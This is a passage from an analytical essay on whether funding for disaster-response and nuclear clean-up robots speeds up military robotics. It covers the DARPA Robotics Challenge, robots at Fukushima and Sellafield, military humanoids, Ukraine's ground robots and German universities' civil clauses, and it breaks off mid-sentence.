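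This history fits poorly with Mark Gubrud's view that DARPA used disaster response as a cover for developing robot soldiers. Before the Robotics Challenge started, the Army already had a walking humanoid, which it had developed openly to test suits. If the challenge gave the armed forces anything, it was what the teams added, chiefly software for using hands, planning footsteps and working over a poor radio link. The Marines also turned down the LS3, a legged robot, although a quieter version might have done better.

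Much of the machinery that the military paid for has since gone out of fashion. Frey and colleagues report that interest in developing hydraulic robots has fallen because they are complicated, expensive, inefficient and noisy, and they leak oil. Newer legged robots mostly use electric motors with very light gearing, which lets the leg give a little when the foot hits the ground. Boston Dynamics says that each of its old robots contributed to its current products. Companies often describe their history this way, but the claim is probably true of what its engineers learned about balance.

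One of those products is Spot, which was much quieter than the LS3 but could carry only 40 pounds. The Marines took a renewed interest in it after giving up on the LS3. It has been used more steadily in nuclear clean-up.

### What radiation does to a robot

Radiation usually damages electronics gradually. A transistor switches a current on and off according to the voltage on its gate, and a thin layer of insulation separates the gate from the current. Gamma rays knock electrons loose in that layer. Most of the electrons escape, but some of the positive charge they leave behind gets stuck and acts like a small extra voltage on the gate. As this charge builds up, the transistor starts to leak current or switch when it shouldn't, and eventually the chip fails. The "snow" that Pratt expected in the robots' cameras appears because each ray that hits the sensor can show up as a speck of light.

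Engineers rate a component by the total radiation dose it can absorb, measured in grays. One gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of material. The component's working life is roughly its rated dose divided by the dose rate around it.

*Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026), by the plant's owner, TEPCO, gives dose rates of about 7 grays an hour at one point in reactor 2 and 15 to 70 at another. At 70 grays an hour, a person would take about four minutes to absorb a dose that is usually fatal without treatment. A small drone that TEPCO built for reactor 3 is rated for 200 grays. It would reach that limit in almost three hours at the highest of these rates and in more than a day at the lowest. Its battery lasts about 13 minutes, so radiation did not limit the flight.

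Operators can limit a robot's radiation exposure by keeping its visits short. They can also leave the electronics outside, as TEPCO did in reactor 2 with a fibrescope, a bundle of glass fibres that carries the picture out to a camera. Lead shielding works too, but it makes the robot heavy. Designers can also buy parts that tolerate more radiation, or use cheap parts and test how long they last. If a robot is cheap enough, operators can plan not to recover it.

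### The machines at Fukushima

Getting a robot in has often been harder than keeping it working inside. The only usable way into the containment vessel of reactor 3, the sealed structure around the reactor, was a pipe about 140 millimetres wide. TEPCO planned to send a crawler 130 millimetres wide through it, carrying two 95-gram drones. According to TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026), the crawler got stuck about half a metre into the pipe. Two sections of the pipe were out of line by a few millimetres, so the crawler's front end tipped, its middle wheels caught on a step and its track lost its grip.

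TEPCO 3D-printed a copy of the pipe, using measurements from cameras inside the real one, and reproduced the fault. It replaced the two middle wheels with ten smaller ones arranged in an arch, fitted a track with better grip and added a rod so that workers could push from behind. The drones flew in March 2026, and their video showed a hole in the reactor's pressure vessel and what was probably melted fuel, as the Associated Press reported in *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (2026).

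On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began using a far larger machine at reactor 2, an arm 22 metres long with 18 joints and a mass of 4.6 tonnes. Operators in a remote control room steer it through an opening in the containment vessel and can change the tool at its tip. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), the plan is for the arm to cut away rails and cables with water jets, scan the interior in 3D and then pick up a few grams of melted fuel. Two earlier attempts, in 2024 and 2025, retrieved about 0.9 grams in total. They used a device built like a fishing rod that could not reach far to the side, according to a Yomiuri report in the local newspaper Iwaki Minpo.

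The arm has civilian origins. IRID, the Japanese institute that developed the arm, reports in *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) that the British company Veolia Nuclear Solutions based it on arms for maintaining experimental fusion reactors. Manufacture started in 2018. The arm reached Japan in 2021, and engineers then tested it for almost five years, partly at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipyard and machinery works in Kobe.

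Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is also a large arms company. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) ranks it 32nd in the world, and the company is part of a joint venture with British and Italian companies to develop a combat aircraft. This is weak evidence of transfer, because a company that size can run a reactor business and an aircraft business that have little in common except their owner. Showing transfer would require evidence that an engineer, a component or a program moved from the robot arm to a weapon, and nothing about the arm's history points to one.

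Software could change this, because a program that can find its way through a dark, wrecked building would interest armies much more than a 22-metre arm does. The Korean news site iNews24, citing the Japanese business daily Nikkei, reported in August 2026 that the Japanese government and TEPCO planned to set up a group of companies and universities by the end of the year to bring AI-controlled robots to Fukushima. Likely projects include drones that survey buildings and arms that cut up pipes. The industry ministry planned a related budget of about 400 billion yen, more than twenty times what DARPA spent on the Robotics Challenge.

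### Sellafield and the warhead makers

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, is one of the most complex nuclear sites in the world. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes a Spot robot that scans rooms, photographs equipment, measures radiation and swabs surfaces for contamination. Boston Dynamics makes the robot, and Createc adapted and maintains it. The first trial, in 2021, lasted three days. In 2023 or 2024 the robot entered one of the highly radioactive areas where people need full protective clothing. In 2025 operators drove it from a science park about eight miles away, and Sellafield now wants to make such work routine.

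Sellafield develops its robots partly through the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration (RAICo). In February 2025 RAICo's members were Sellafield, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the University of Manchester. AWE, which designs, builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, joined later that year.

BEC Business Cluster's *RAICo welcomes fifth member* presents AWE's membership as a gain for clean-up. AWE has old buildings to dismantle, where RAICo can test robots in real conditions. But AWE's chief technologist, Giles Hartill, also looked forward to sharing robotics and AI "across the defence and civil nuclear domains" and to faster progress on AWE's own programmes. This is the most direct link between civil nuclear robots and weapons work, because the civil and military sides belong to the same collaboration.

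This does not mean that AWE will use the robots to make warheads. Someone has to clean up old weapons buildings whatever one thinks of the weapons, and they are as dangerous to work in as civil nuclear buildings. Sellafield itself was never purely civil. In 2023 the Decommissioning Authority's head of research described the aim of its robotics as cleaning up the country's "civil nuclear legacy", according to the slides of UKAEA's *RAICo Suppliers Event* (2023). But the site also took part in Britain's early nuclear weapons programmes, according to the IET's *Robot dogs could help decommission Sellafield nuclear plant after successful trials*, so some of its waste comes from weapons work.

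RAICo's tools move between sites. Its robotic swabbing tool passed a test at a fusion laboratory near Oxford in 2025 before Sellafield tried it, according to *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* (2026). No technical barrier would stop AWE from using it too.

### An army supplies the radiation

Armed forces also help organise contests for nuclear robots. The European Robotics Hackathon, or EnRicH, takes place every two years at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in a nuclear power station that Austria built but never switched on. Its reactor is the same type as those at Fukushima. Frank Schneider of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, started the contest in 2017 with the Austrian army's armaments office, as Fraunhofer FKIE's *Robots practice for nuclear emergencies* explains.

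The Austrian military hosts the European Robotics Hackathon and brings real radioactive sources for the robots to find. In 2025 there were five, but the teams were not told how many. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Robots and drones put to the test at the European Robotics Hackathon* describes fifteen teams, some of them school pupils, who had thirty minutes a run to search for dummies, map the building and handle objects. The judges included an official from the German armed forces' test centre for land vehicles and an expert from a German nuclear emergency service.

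Radio was the main problem, as it had been in DARPA's contests. Metre-thick concrete blocked the signal, and one Polish team's robot sat in a corridor and did not respond to commands. Another Polish team, Husarion, ran a fibre-optic cable to its robot and kept contact in the furthest corners of the plant. Drone pilots in Ukraine also use fibre-optic cables, because an enemy cannot jam them. The two groups seem to have arrived at the idea separately, since both had a radio problem and the cable is an old solution.

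Rescuers gain from this arrangement. An Austrian general called EnRicH the only contest in Europe with real radiation, and a university could hardly have supplied the sources and the building alone. The armed forces get an early look at what the teams can do, and they have a defensive reason to be interested, since soldiers may have to work where someone has released radioactive or chemical material. But in four days at Zwentendorf, an army could also learn a lot about which small European companies are good at indoor mapping.

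### Which nuclear skills matter to weapons

"Weapons work" can mean robots that fight or factories that make nuclear warheads, and nuclear skills are useful to them in different degrees.

| Skill | Value to a fighting robot | Value in a warhead plant |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation-tolerant electronics | Low, except after a nuclear attack | Low to moderate |
| Remote handling | High for bomb disposal and moving ammunition, low for shooting | High |
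| Squeezing through pipes | Low | Low |
| Mapping indoors without satellite navigation | High | Low |
| Detecting contamination | Moderate, for units that deal with chemical or radioactive hazards | High |

Radiation hardening has little use on the battlefield, because very few battlefields are radioactive, even though it sounds the most military of these capabilities and export rules single it out. Hardened chips matter for satellites and for missiles that have to keep working near a nuclear explosion, and armed forces have long paid for their own. The explosion's radiation arrives in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a robot in a reactor building absorbs it over hours. The sudden pulse can upset a chip that would have survived the same dose spread over a day, so a camera that lasts at Fukushima may not be fit for a missile. Warhead plants also have little need for radiation hardening,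 because plutonium is dangerous mainly to people who breathe it in and gives off far less penetrating radiation than melted reactor fuel.

Remote handling is more useful to the military. Someone who can cut, grip and pack debris through a camera can do similar work on an unexploded bomb, and a robot that handles plutonium behind glass protects the workers in a warhead plant. But bomb squads already had capable arms and needed them to be light and quick. The Fukushima arm weighs as much as a small truck, took eight years to get from the factory to the reactor, and fits only one opening in one building.

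## Does safety funding speed up military autonomy?

Safety funding, meaning money for rescue, nuclear clean-up and bomb disposal robots, speeds up military robots only if armed forces would otherwise have had them later. The size of the effect is how much later they would have had a capability if nobody had paid for the rescue programme. If DARPA had never held the Robotics Challenge (DRC), for example, armed forces would still have wanted robots that can get through a building, and companies and laboratories would still have worked on them.

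Nobody has measured this for the DRC. Rough arithmetic can still show which facts the answer depends on.

### A rough estimate

The DRC cost about $95 million. Assume that 30 percent of the money paid for work that armed forces can use. Assume also that half of this work would not have happened without the DRC, because nobody else would have paid for it. Both percentages are guesses. They give

$95 million × 0.30 × 0.50 = $14.25 million

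of useful extra work. Now assume that the armed forces spend $100 million a year on the same capability. They would have needed 0.1425 of a year, or about seven weeks, to pay for that work themselves. If they spend only $10 million a year, the saving is about seventeen months.

The published contracts partly support the 30 percent figure. DARPA paid about $10.9 million for the Atlas robots, about $1.8 million each to seven teams that were building robots, and up to $375,000 each to eleven teams that wrote software. That is roughly $28 million, or 29 percent of the total. This sum leaves out later payments to teams and includes work on turning valves, which few soldiers need.

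The other guess, that half of the work would not have happened otherwise, is harder to check. The Army had already paid for PETMAN, a humanoid that tested protective suits, and the Navy paid for a firefighting humanoid, so humanoids had some military funding apart from the contest. KAIST, the winner, took little money from DARPA and might have built much the same robot without the contest.

The time a rescue programme saves the military does not depend on the total cost of the capability. If a usable military humanoid costs K to develop and the armed forces spend M a year, development takes K/M years. If a rescue programme contributes X, development takes (K − X)/M years, a saving of X/M years. When spending grows over time, the relevant M is the rate in the last year of development, because that is when the armed forces would otherwise have to make up the programme's $14.25 million of early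 work. So even if armies spent only $10 million a year on humanoids in 2013, the saving is seven weeks rather than seventeen months if they are spending $100 million a year when the robot is ready.

### Published budgets

Published figures can replace the assumed military spending, though none of them covers quite the right thing. The US Army's humanoid robot competition, xTechHumanoid, offered up to $490,000 in prizes and $1.25 million in follow-on awards (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). Foundation, a San Francisco humanoid start-up, has won $24 million in research contracts with the US military (Parakilas, 2026, *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*). The other figures in this table, which are older, are the contract for the LS3, the four-legged robot that the Marines gave up, and two Defense Department totals.

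| Military spending used for comparison | Dollars a year | Time that $14.25 million saves |
|---|---|---|
| Army humanoid competition, 2025–26 | 1.74 million | about 8 years |
| Foundation's contracts, if they run for two years | 12 million | about 14 months |
| LS3 contract, $32 million over 30 months | 12.8 million | about 13 months |
| Defense Department autonomy research, 2015 | 149 million | about 5 weeks |
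| Defense Department money earmarked for autonomy in 2015, $18 billion over five years | 3.6 billion | about a day and a half |

The estimates range from a day and a half to eight years, so people can get the answer they want by choosing the right budget. The eight-year figure is the easiest to dismiss because the Army uses prize competitions to find out what companies have already built, mostly at their own expense. The same is true of another Army competition, in which twenty autonomy companies each received $20,000 and the chance to compete for up to $2 million in prototype funding, according to the Bush Combat Development Complex in Texas. The $18 billion behind the shortest estimate covers aircraft, ships and much else unrelated to walking through a building.

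The LS3 contract and the 2015 research budget are the most sensible comparisons. The LS3 was only one robot, so its contract understates what the military spent on legged movement. The research budget overstates it because nearly half went to cooperation between people and machines. The DRC therefore probably saved the armed forces between five weeks and a little over a year, if the two guessed percentages are right. If the useful extra work was twice as large, both ends of the range double.

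Civilian companies make the saving smaller because they spend money on the same problems and armies can buy the results. If companies worldwide spend $1 billion a year on humanoids (an assumption, and perhaps a low one), $14.25 million would fund about five days of their work.

### Reasons to distrust the estimate

The arithmetic is based on each dollar of rescue money buying a fixed amount of progress. A contest can produce more progress per dollar if it makes other people's later work more productive. If the DRC had made all later work on humanoids 5 percent more productive, work that would have taken ten years would have taken about nine and a half, whatever the level of spending. The improvements to the Gazebo simulator are the most plausible example of such a gain, since other researchers could use them for free.

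A contest can also prompt others to spend. Defense One suggested in 2015 that KAIST's victory might help the Defense Department as a wake-up call to large American contractors, which had been reluctant to get into robotics. Lockheed Martin was the only major corporation that took part. There is little sign that the DRC prompted the contractors to move into robotics, and Google, which spent far more on robotics at the time than DARPA did on the contest, had made its purchases before the Trials.

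Other effects would reduce the time that disaster research saves the military. An engineer who spends three years on walking robots for disaster response does not spend them on a combat robot, so in a field with few such engineers a rescue programme might even delay military work. An army also gains time only if it was waiting for the engineering. The US Army never used its armed SWORDS robots in combat, and finishing the engineering earlier would not have changed that. Earlier engineering also would not remove the barriers that Maaike Verbruggen describes, such as slow procurement and a lack of military data.

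The estimate also depends on which country's armed forces it covers. Rescue programmes publish much of what they learn, so every army can read it. A free result saves ten times as much time for an army that spends $10 million a year on legged robots as for one that spends $100 million, if the smaller spender has engineers who can use it. American research on four-legged robots, described below, seems to have helped a foreign competitor more than it helped American manufacturers.

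### Humanoids in 2026

Events since 2015 can show whether the robots that armies are now trying descend from rescue programmes, but they cannot confirm a saving of seven weeks, because nobody would notice such a small difference in a military humanoid's arrival date.

In June 2015 Defense One wrote that robots like Atlas and CHIMP could be more than a decade away from real action, "depending upon whom you ask". Alexander Leonessa of Virginia Tech expected robots to be useful much earlier for simple jobs such as counting buried land mines. Peter Singer did not expect robots to do what a Green Beret can do, but thought they would play a role in the next major war. All three forecasts have held up well. More than a decade later, in September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, was still challenging people to achieve the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid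 robot" within six months.

#### The US Army's competition

Alex is the American humanoid with the clearest link to a rescue programme. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Alex was one of five winners of xTechHumanoid, which the Army announced on 29 September 2026. The Army wanted to see how far commercial humanoids had come and whether they could help soldiers. *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) lists reconnaissance, bomb disposal and logistics among the jobs the Army had in mind.

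The competition drew 103 proposals. Ten companies and institutes reached the final, and nine of them demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News. The rules allowed up to two winning humanoids and three winning subsystems. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the Army chose one humanoid and four subsystems: two power sources, a set of fingertip sensors, and software that turns a commander's intentions into robot actions. Perhaps only one complete robot impressed the judges. The military group behind the competition plans to work next on power, since batteries limit how long the robots can stay in the field.

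Alex comes from IHMC, the Florida institute that finished second in the DRC. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) describes a robot with 29 joints, IHMC-designed motors that give way when the limb is pushed, armour against bullets, and "hybrid autonomy", in which AI and a human operator share control.

Part of the path from the disaster contest to the armoured military robot is direct. IHMC worked on both, and the DRC set out to teach how a person and a robot can share control. But the hardware is not from the DRC. IHMC competed there with a hydraulic Atlas that belonged to DARPA, while Alex is an electric robot with new motors. IHMC has also had Navy money for humanoids since then, so some of its knowledge would exist without the contest. The Army's backing is modest. Under the published rules, a finalist received $25,000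 and a winning humanoid another $75,000, for a total of one tenth of the $1 million that IHMC won in Pomona.

If IHMC had never entered the DRC, the Army could still have held its competition and looked at other people's robots. It would have lost one good entrant but would still have had humanoids to test.

#### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation, one of the recent wave of commercial humanoid start-ups, designed its Phantom MK-1 robot for war, and the robot did not come out of a rescue programme. According to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*, Foundation sent two of the robots to Ukraine in 2026 to test them at fetching and carrying supplies in dangerous places. The company says this was the first known use of humanoids in an active war zone. Ukrainian officials took part in the tests, and the US government supported them.

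Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) reports that the Phantom MK-1 is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 175 pounds and can carry 44 pounds. In Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a journalist who saw one reports that it has no battery, no protection from dust or water and no proper wrists, and that it cannot get up if it falls, which CHIMP could do in 2015. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, promises that the next model will run for about six hours, recover from falls and have wrists that help it to fire weapons. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports that Foundation, which has a commercial interest in the prediction, thinks humanoids may become weapons by 2027.

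#### China

China's armed forces have a much bigger industry to draw on. For *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026), Reuters examined more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and official documents, and found that military institutions were testing humanoids and trying to buy both robots and the technology to train them. These efforts increased in 2025 and 2026. Reuters found no evidence that an armed humanoid had joined an operational unit.

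The most detailed plan in the investigation is an August 2025 study by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology. In its scenario, six robots (humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles) join two assault teams to clear an enemy-held building room by room. The researchers based the scenario on equipment they expected to be available between 2030 and 2035. They left out the robots' weapons, the rules for opening fire and what the robots should do about civilians. Sruti (2026) reported in *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* on 3 December 2026 that China had unveiled a humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work. A rescue robot could have nearly the same job description, but that similarity is not evidence that the two share a technical origin.

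The traceable origins of military humanoid robots are mostly commercial. Baptista cites a bank's estimate that Chinese manufacturers shipped about 95 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025. At games in August 2026, the Chinese humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Two days after the games ended, the Chinese army's newspaper called for such technology to move faster from laboratories to training grounds. Kartikeya Walia, a robotics researcher, argues that the mechanical problems of walking on two legs are now largely solved and that China's strength is having motors, gears, sensors, software and factories in one industrial system (Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*).

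Walia lists ROS 2 and Gazebo among the basic software behind humanoids. Gazebo is the one tool he mentions with a rescue connection, because DARPA paid to adapt it for the DRC. The DRC may therefore have given Chinese engineers a slightly better simulator. They would have managed without it, since most of the training that teaches robots to walk now happens in simulators that run on graphics chips.

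The influence of military funding is much easier to trace. Martina (2026) reports in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* that Unitree, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of legged robots, based its most successful robot dogs on research funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes. Ben Katz, who helped develop the small four-legged robot Mini Cheetah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to it, "to the millimeter". Unitree did nothing underhand, because the researchers had published their results openly.

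Unitree's Go2 went on sale in 2023 for $1,600, and in 2025 the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids. Chinese state television has shown another Unitree robot carrying a weapon on an army exercise. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, but in June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies.

This history weakens the case of critics who single out rescue programmes. The research that helped put a weapon on a Chinese robot dog came from an army laboratory and was not labelled as rescue research, and it reached a foreign army through a civilian company. If the US government had stopped funding disaster response robots in 2012 but continued everything else, Unitree would still have had Mini Cheetah to learn from. The history also gives some support to the critics' broader point, because a cheap consumer robot turned out to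 be the fastest way for published research to reach soldiers, and the researchers had no say in it.

Public reports on the American and Chinese humanoids describe plans to fire weapons but no confirmed live-fire test. *Drone carrying M250 machine gun completes firing test* (Seck, 2026) describes a heavy quadcopter drone that did fire at targets in autumn 2026. The test required it to identify and engage targets from the air. It belongs to the line of armed drones and has no obvious origin in rescue robots.

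### Ground robots in Ukraine

Singer's prediction came true in Ukraine, where armies use uncrewed ground vehicles on a scale nobody at the DRC had seen. Ukrainian forces recorded 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports 31,769 missions in November, more than a thousand a day, and 203,019 in the first eleven months of the year.

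The Defence Ministry takes these figures from a system that gives units points for each successful mission they log. Units can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a good reason to log every trip, and some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. But a fourfold rise in ten months is hard to explain by better record-keeping alone. The number grew by only about 1 percent between October and November.

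Most of the missions are simple supply runs. Small camera drones that pilots steer into their targets have made the area near the front too dangerous for trucks to bring in food and ammunition or take out the wounded. Ukraine therefore invested heavily in ground robots, and almost every brigade now has a unit or a company working on them. Robots also lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. In EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), a battalion commander said that robots carried about 80 percent of the Third Army Corps' frontline supplies. He also described a bomber drone dropping a ground robot full of explosives behind Russian positions.

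Attacks are rarer and do not always work. In early November, Russian sources reported that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, with payloads that included grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. No soldiers went with them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones won, but thinks the loss will not matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. The account comes from the side that repelled the attack, so the figure of 28 may be inaccurate.

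Russia also uses ground robots and loses many of them. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026), but the Ukrainian General Staff's own count was 3,213 since 2022. The two figures must measure different things, such as hits and confirmed losses, or one of them is wrong. Either way, Russia has lost thousands of robots, and no army could afford to lose DRC humanoids in such numbers, because they cost up to several million dollars each.

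Ukraine's ground robots appear to be local designs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives* describes soldiers and engineers there developing robots for supply, evacuation and combat. Nobody has traced the robots' parts, and some may well run software that rescue teams also use. But the robots came into use when they did mainly because they were needed. Remotely driven tracked robots were already common in Iraq in 2007, and the US Army did not use thousands of them to carry supplies because its trucks could still get through. Rescue programmes probably did almost nothing to speed up the largest use of ground robots in any war so far.

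### Why wheels beat legs at the front

Parakilas argues that wheeled and tracked robots have the advantage over humanoids because they are simpler, cheaper, lower to the ground and perhaps more likely to survive. Alex has 29 joints that each need something to drive them and can fail, while a simple cart needs a few motors. The cart also stays upright when its power fails or a blast knocks it sideways. A man-sized robot walking across a field is easy for a drone pilot to see. South Korea's wheeled Arion-SMET can also carry more than twenty times as much as the humanoid Phantom.

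Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Baptista that better balance and endurance could make humanoids useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, where they could climb and handle things. For simple scouting or carrying supplies, she thought four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers. The DRC showed something similar in 2015, when four of the top five robots did not rely on two legs alone. The falls at the contest may have saved an army more time than the successes did, if they persuaded it not to start a humanoid programme.

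### Movement, handling and choosing targets

The 30 percent in the estimate lumps together skills that armies need to very different degrees, and the answer changes when they are separated.

Rescue programmes contributed most to movement, and five of the DRC's eight tasks were mainly about getting somewhere. But armies also funded walking robots directly, and companies now spend heavily on them, so others would soon have done the work if rescue programmes had not. A reasonable guess is that rescue funding sped up walking by a few weeks. It would have saved almost no time for a wheeled cart on a track in Ukraine, which does not need to walk. Rescue funding may have saved more time on navigation without a radio link. Parakilas counts communications and electronic warfare among the main obstacles to using ground robots at the front, and robots in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge learned to explore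 out of contact and come back. Applying the same two guesses to that contest's $82 million gives $12.3 million of useful extra work, or about a month of the Defense Department's 2015 research budget. The useful share might be higher than 30 percent for this skill, since robots need it when enemy jamming cuts them off.

Rescue money probably made more difference to handling, at least for a time. Most of the other DRC tasks involved turning valves, using a drill or moving plugs. Armies were spending little on robot hands outside bomb disposal, so each dollar of rescue money saved more time. Hands are still a weak point. The Army gave one of its five prizes to fingertip sensors, China's military researchers are concentrating partly on manipulation, and Foundation's first robot lacks both strength and dexterity. But an army gains less from good hands than from good wheels. A supply cart does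 not need hands, except perhaps to lift a wounded soldier aboard, and a gun on a mount needs none. Companies that want humanoids to work in car plants are now spending more on hands than any rescue programme has, so whatever lead the DRC gave has probably gone.

The useful share is close to zero for choosing targets. None of the eight DRC tasks required a robot to pick out a person. The closest rescue equivalent is the Subterranean Challenge's software for finding mannequins, which any competent team could build from ordinary image-recognition methods. If the useful share is 1 percent instead of 30, $95 million pays for $475,000 of extra work, or less than two days of spending at $100 million a year.

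Armies are moving towards autonomous weapons by routes other than rescue research. The quadcopter with the machine gun had to identify its targets as well as hit them. Foundation says that a human operator will decide whether its robots fire, and the July 2025 article in the Chinese army's newspaper discussed letting robots shoot at a living target once a person had verified it. Under that arrangement, the robot might fire some time after the person confirms the target, when the target has moved, surrendered or walked behind someone else. Rescue programmes have taught engineers very little about that problem.

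## Separating rescue from weapons when research is funded and published

If rescue programmes bring military robots forward by only weeks or months, rules that separate rescue research from weapons research can't delay weapons by much more than that. Some researchers want such rules anyway, because they don't want to work for an army, and a rule can keep them out of military work even if it doesn't slow the army at all. These rules can apply when someone pays for the research, when a university accepts the project, or when the researchers publish.

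### Civilian money for the same robots

A civilian sponsor could have run something like the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC). In October 2018 Japan's economy ministry and its technology agency, NEDO, held the first World Robot Summit in Tokyo, which included a contest in preventing disasters at industrial plants. Hector, a rescue robot team from the German university TU Darmstadt, won the contest, according to the university's *Team Hector siegt beim World Robot Summit 2018 in Japan* (2018). Hector had also qualified for the DRC Finals, so the same group built rescue robots for both a military and a civilian sponsor.

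If a civilian ministry had paid for the DRC, the teams would not have had to license their technology to DARPA, and no budget document would have listed Special Forces among the expected users. The founders of SCHAFT might have kept their posts at the University of Tokyo.

The robots would have gained much the same skills under a civilian sponsor. At a RoboCup rescue contest described by emergenCITY, a German research centre, the organisers disrupted the radio link to encourage robots that work alone, as DARPA had done. A civilian sponsor also can't choose who reads the results. The US military, for example, built ROS-M on civilian software.

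Finding a civilian sponsor is harder. Japan's economy ministry has its own reason to pay for such robots because it has a wrecked power station to clean up. It seems unlikely that any American civilian agency would have spent as much as DARPA did, when hardly any fire rescue teams owned a robot.

### What a civil clause is

Many German universities have a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to research and teach only for peaceful or civilian purposes. *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (AStA Uni Paderborn, 2026), a guide by the University of Paderborn's student body, traces the idea to the years after 1945, when the Allies imposed a clause on a technical university in Berlin, whose military technology department had worked for the Nazis. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) reports that the University of Bremen was the first to adopt one voluntarily, in 1986. Twelve universities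 had a clause in 2009, and more than 70 did by mid-2026.

Most clauses have little legal force. In 2014 the Humanistische Union, a German civil rights group, described such a commitment as a declaration of intent that a university could break without legal consequences. Bremen's clause is stronger because the state wrote it into its higher education law in 2015 after repeated disputes over work with arms companies.

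Under the clause that TU Darmstadt debated in 2012, research must pursue only peaceful goals, but it merely "should" serve civilian purposes. The philosopher Hubig (2012) defended the requirement of peaceful goals. He argued that it does not restrict academic freedom, because violence limits people's freedom and freedom therefore depends on peace. He distinguished these goals from purposes, the particular results that a project aims at. The university's guidance allows for research that has a military purpose and a peaceful goal, such as equipment to protect United Nations peacekeepers.

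### Checking the DRC against a clause

TU Darmstadt (2012) announced on 2 October that its university assembly had unanimously adopted the clause. By the end of that month, the university had joined Virginia Tech and the company TORC Robotics in Team ViGIR, which had DARPA funding to compete in the DRC. TU Darmstadt (2013) reported that the Darmstadt group wrote the software that ran on board the team's Atlas robot.

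After a senate meeting in November 2014, TU Darmstadt issued *Completing the Zivilklausel checklist*, notes for researchers that explain eight questions about a proposed project. It is unclear whether anyone checked Team ViGIR's work against the clause, but the likely answers to the questions are fairly easy to work out.

| Question | Team ViGIR's work in the DRC |
|---|---|
| 1. Is it only pure research? | No. The team wrote software for a particular robot. |
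| 2. Are the objectives peaceful? | Yes, as DARPA stated them: disaster response. |
| 3. Are the purposes exclusively civilian? | Doubtful. DARPA expected soldiers to use the results. |
| 4. Are there military purposes beyond protection, supply, reconnaissance and immediate defence? | None in the contest's tasks. |
| 5. Do the researchers optimise the work for peaceful use? | Mostly. They worked on doors, valves and drills, but nothing ruled out other uses. |
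| 6. Is the client a military institution? | Yes. |
| 7. Could the university become dependent on the client? | Probably not, from one contest. |
| 8. Could military secrecy delay publication? | No. The team published its software. |

The answer to Question 6 is clearly yes, but under the notes a military client is only a reason to examine dependence closely, not a ground for refusal. A researcher with a borderline project can add a statement or consult the ethics commission. So the DRC work would probably have passed.

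One of the examples supports the opposite conclusion. In the notes, number theory research counts as military in purpose if a defence ministry pays for it. By that reasoning, defence funding alone can also give a rescue robot a military purpose, and the university would then have had to decide whether the peaceful goal was enough.

Some designers deliberately build rescue robots too light to armour, but this doesn't restrict the robots to peaceful use. The Dallas police robot didn't need armour to carry an explosive to a gunman. A light body also doesn't limit how software is used, and software was Darmstadt's contribution to Team ViGIR.

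If Darmstadt and Bonn had stayed away, the DRC Finals would have lost three of their 23 teams, including the fourth-placed team but none of the prize winners. That would have kept some German researchers out of a military programme, as supporters of the clauses want, but it would have made little difference to what the American armed forces learned.

### Universities and states drop their clauses

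Civil clauses have lost ground since Germany began to rearm after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Bavaria has gone furthest, with a state law that has banned them at universities since August 2024. A trade union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law, and the state's constitutional court ruled on 3 March 2026.

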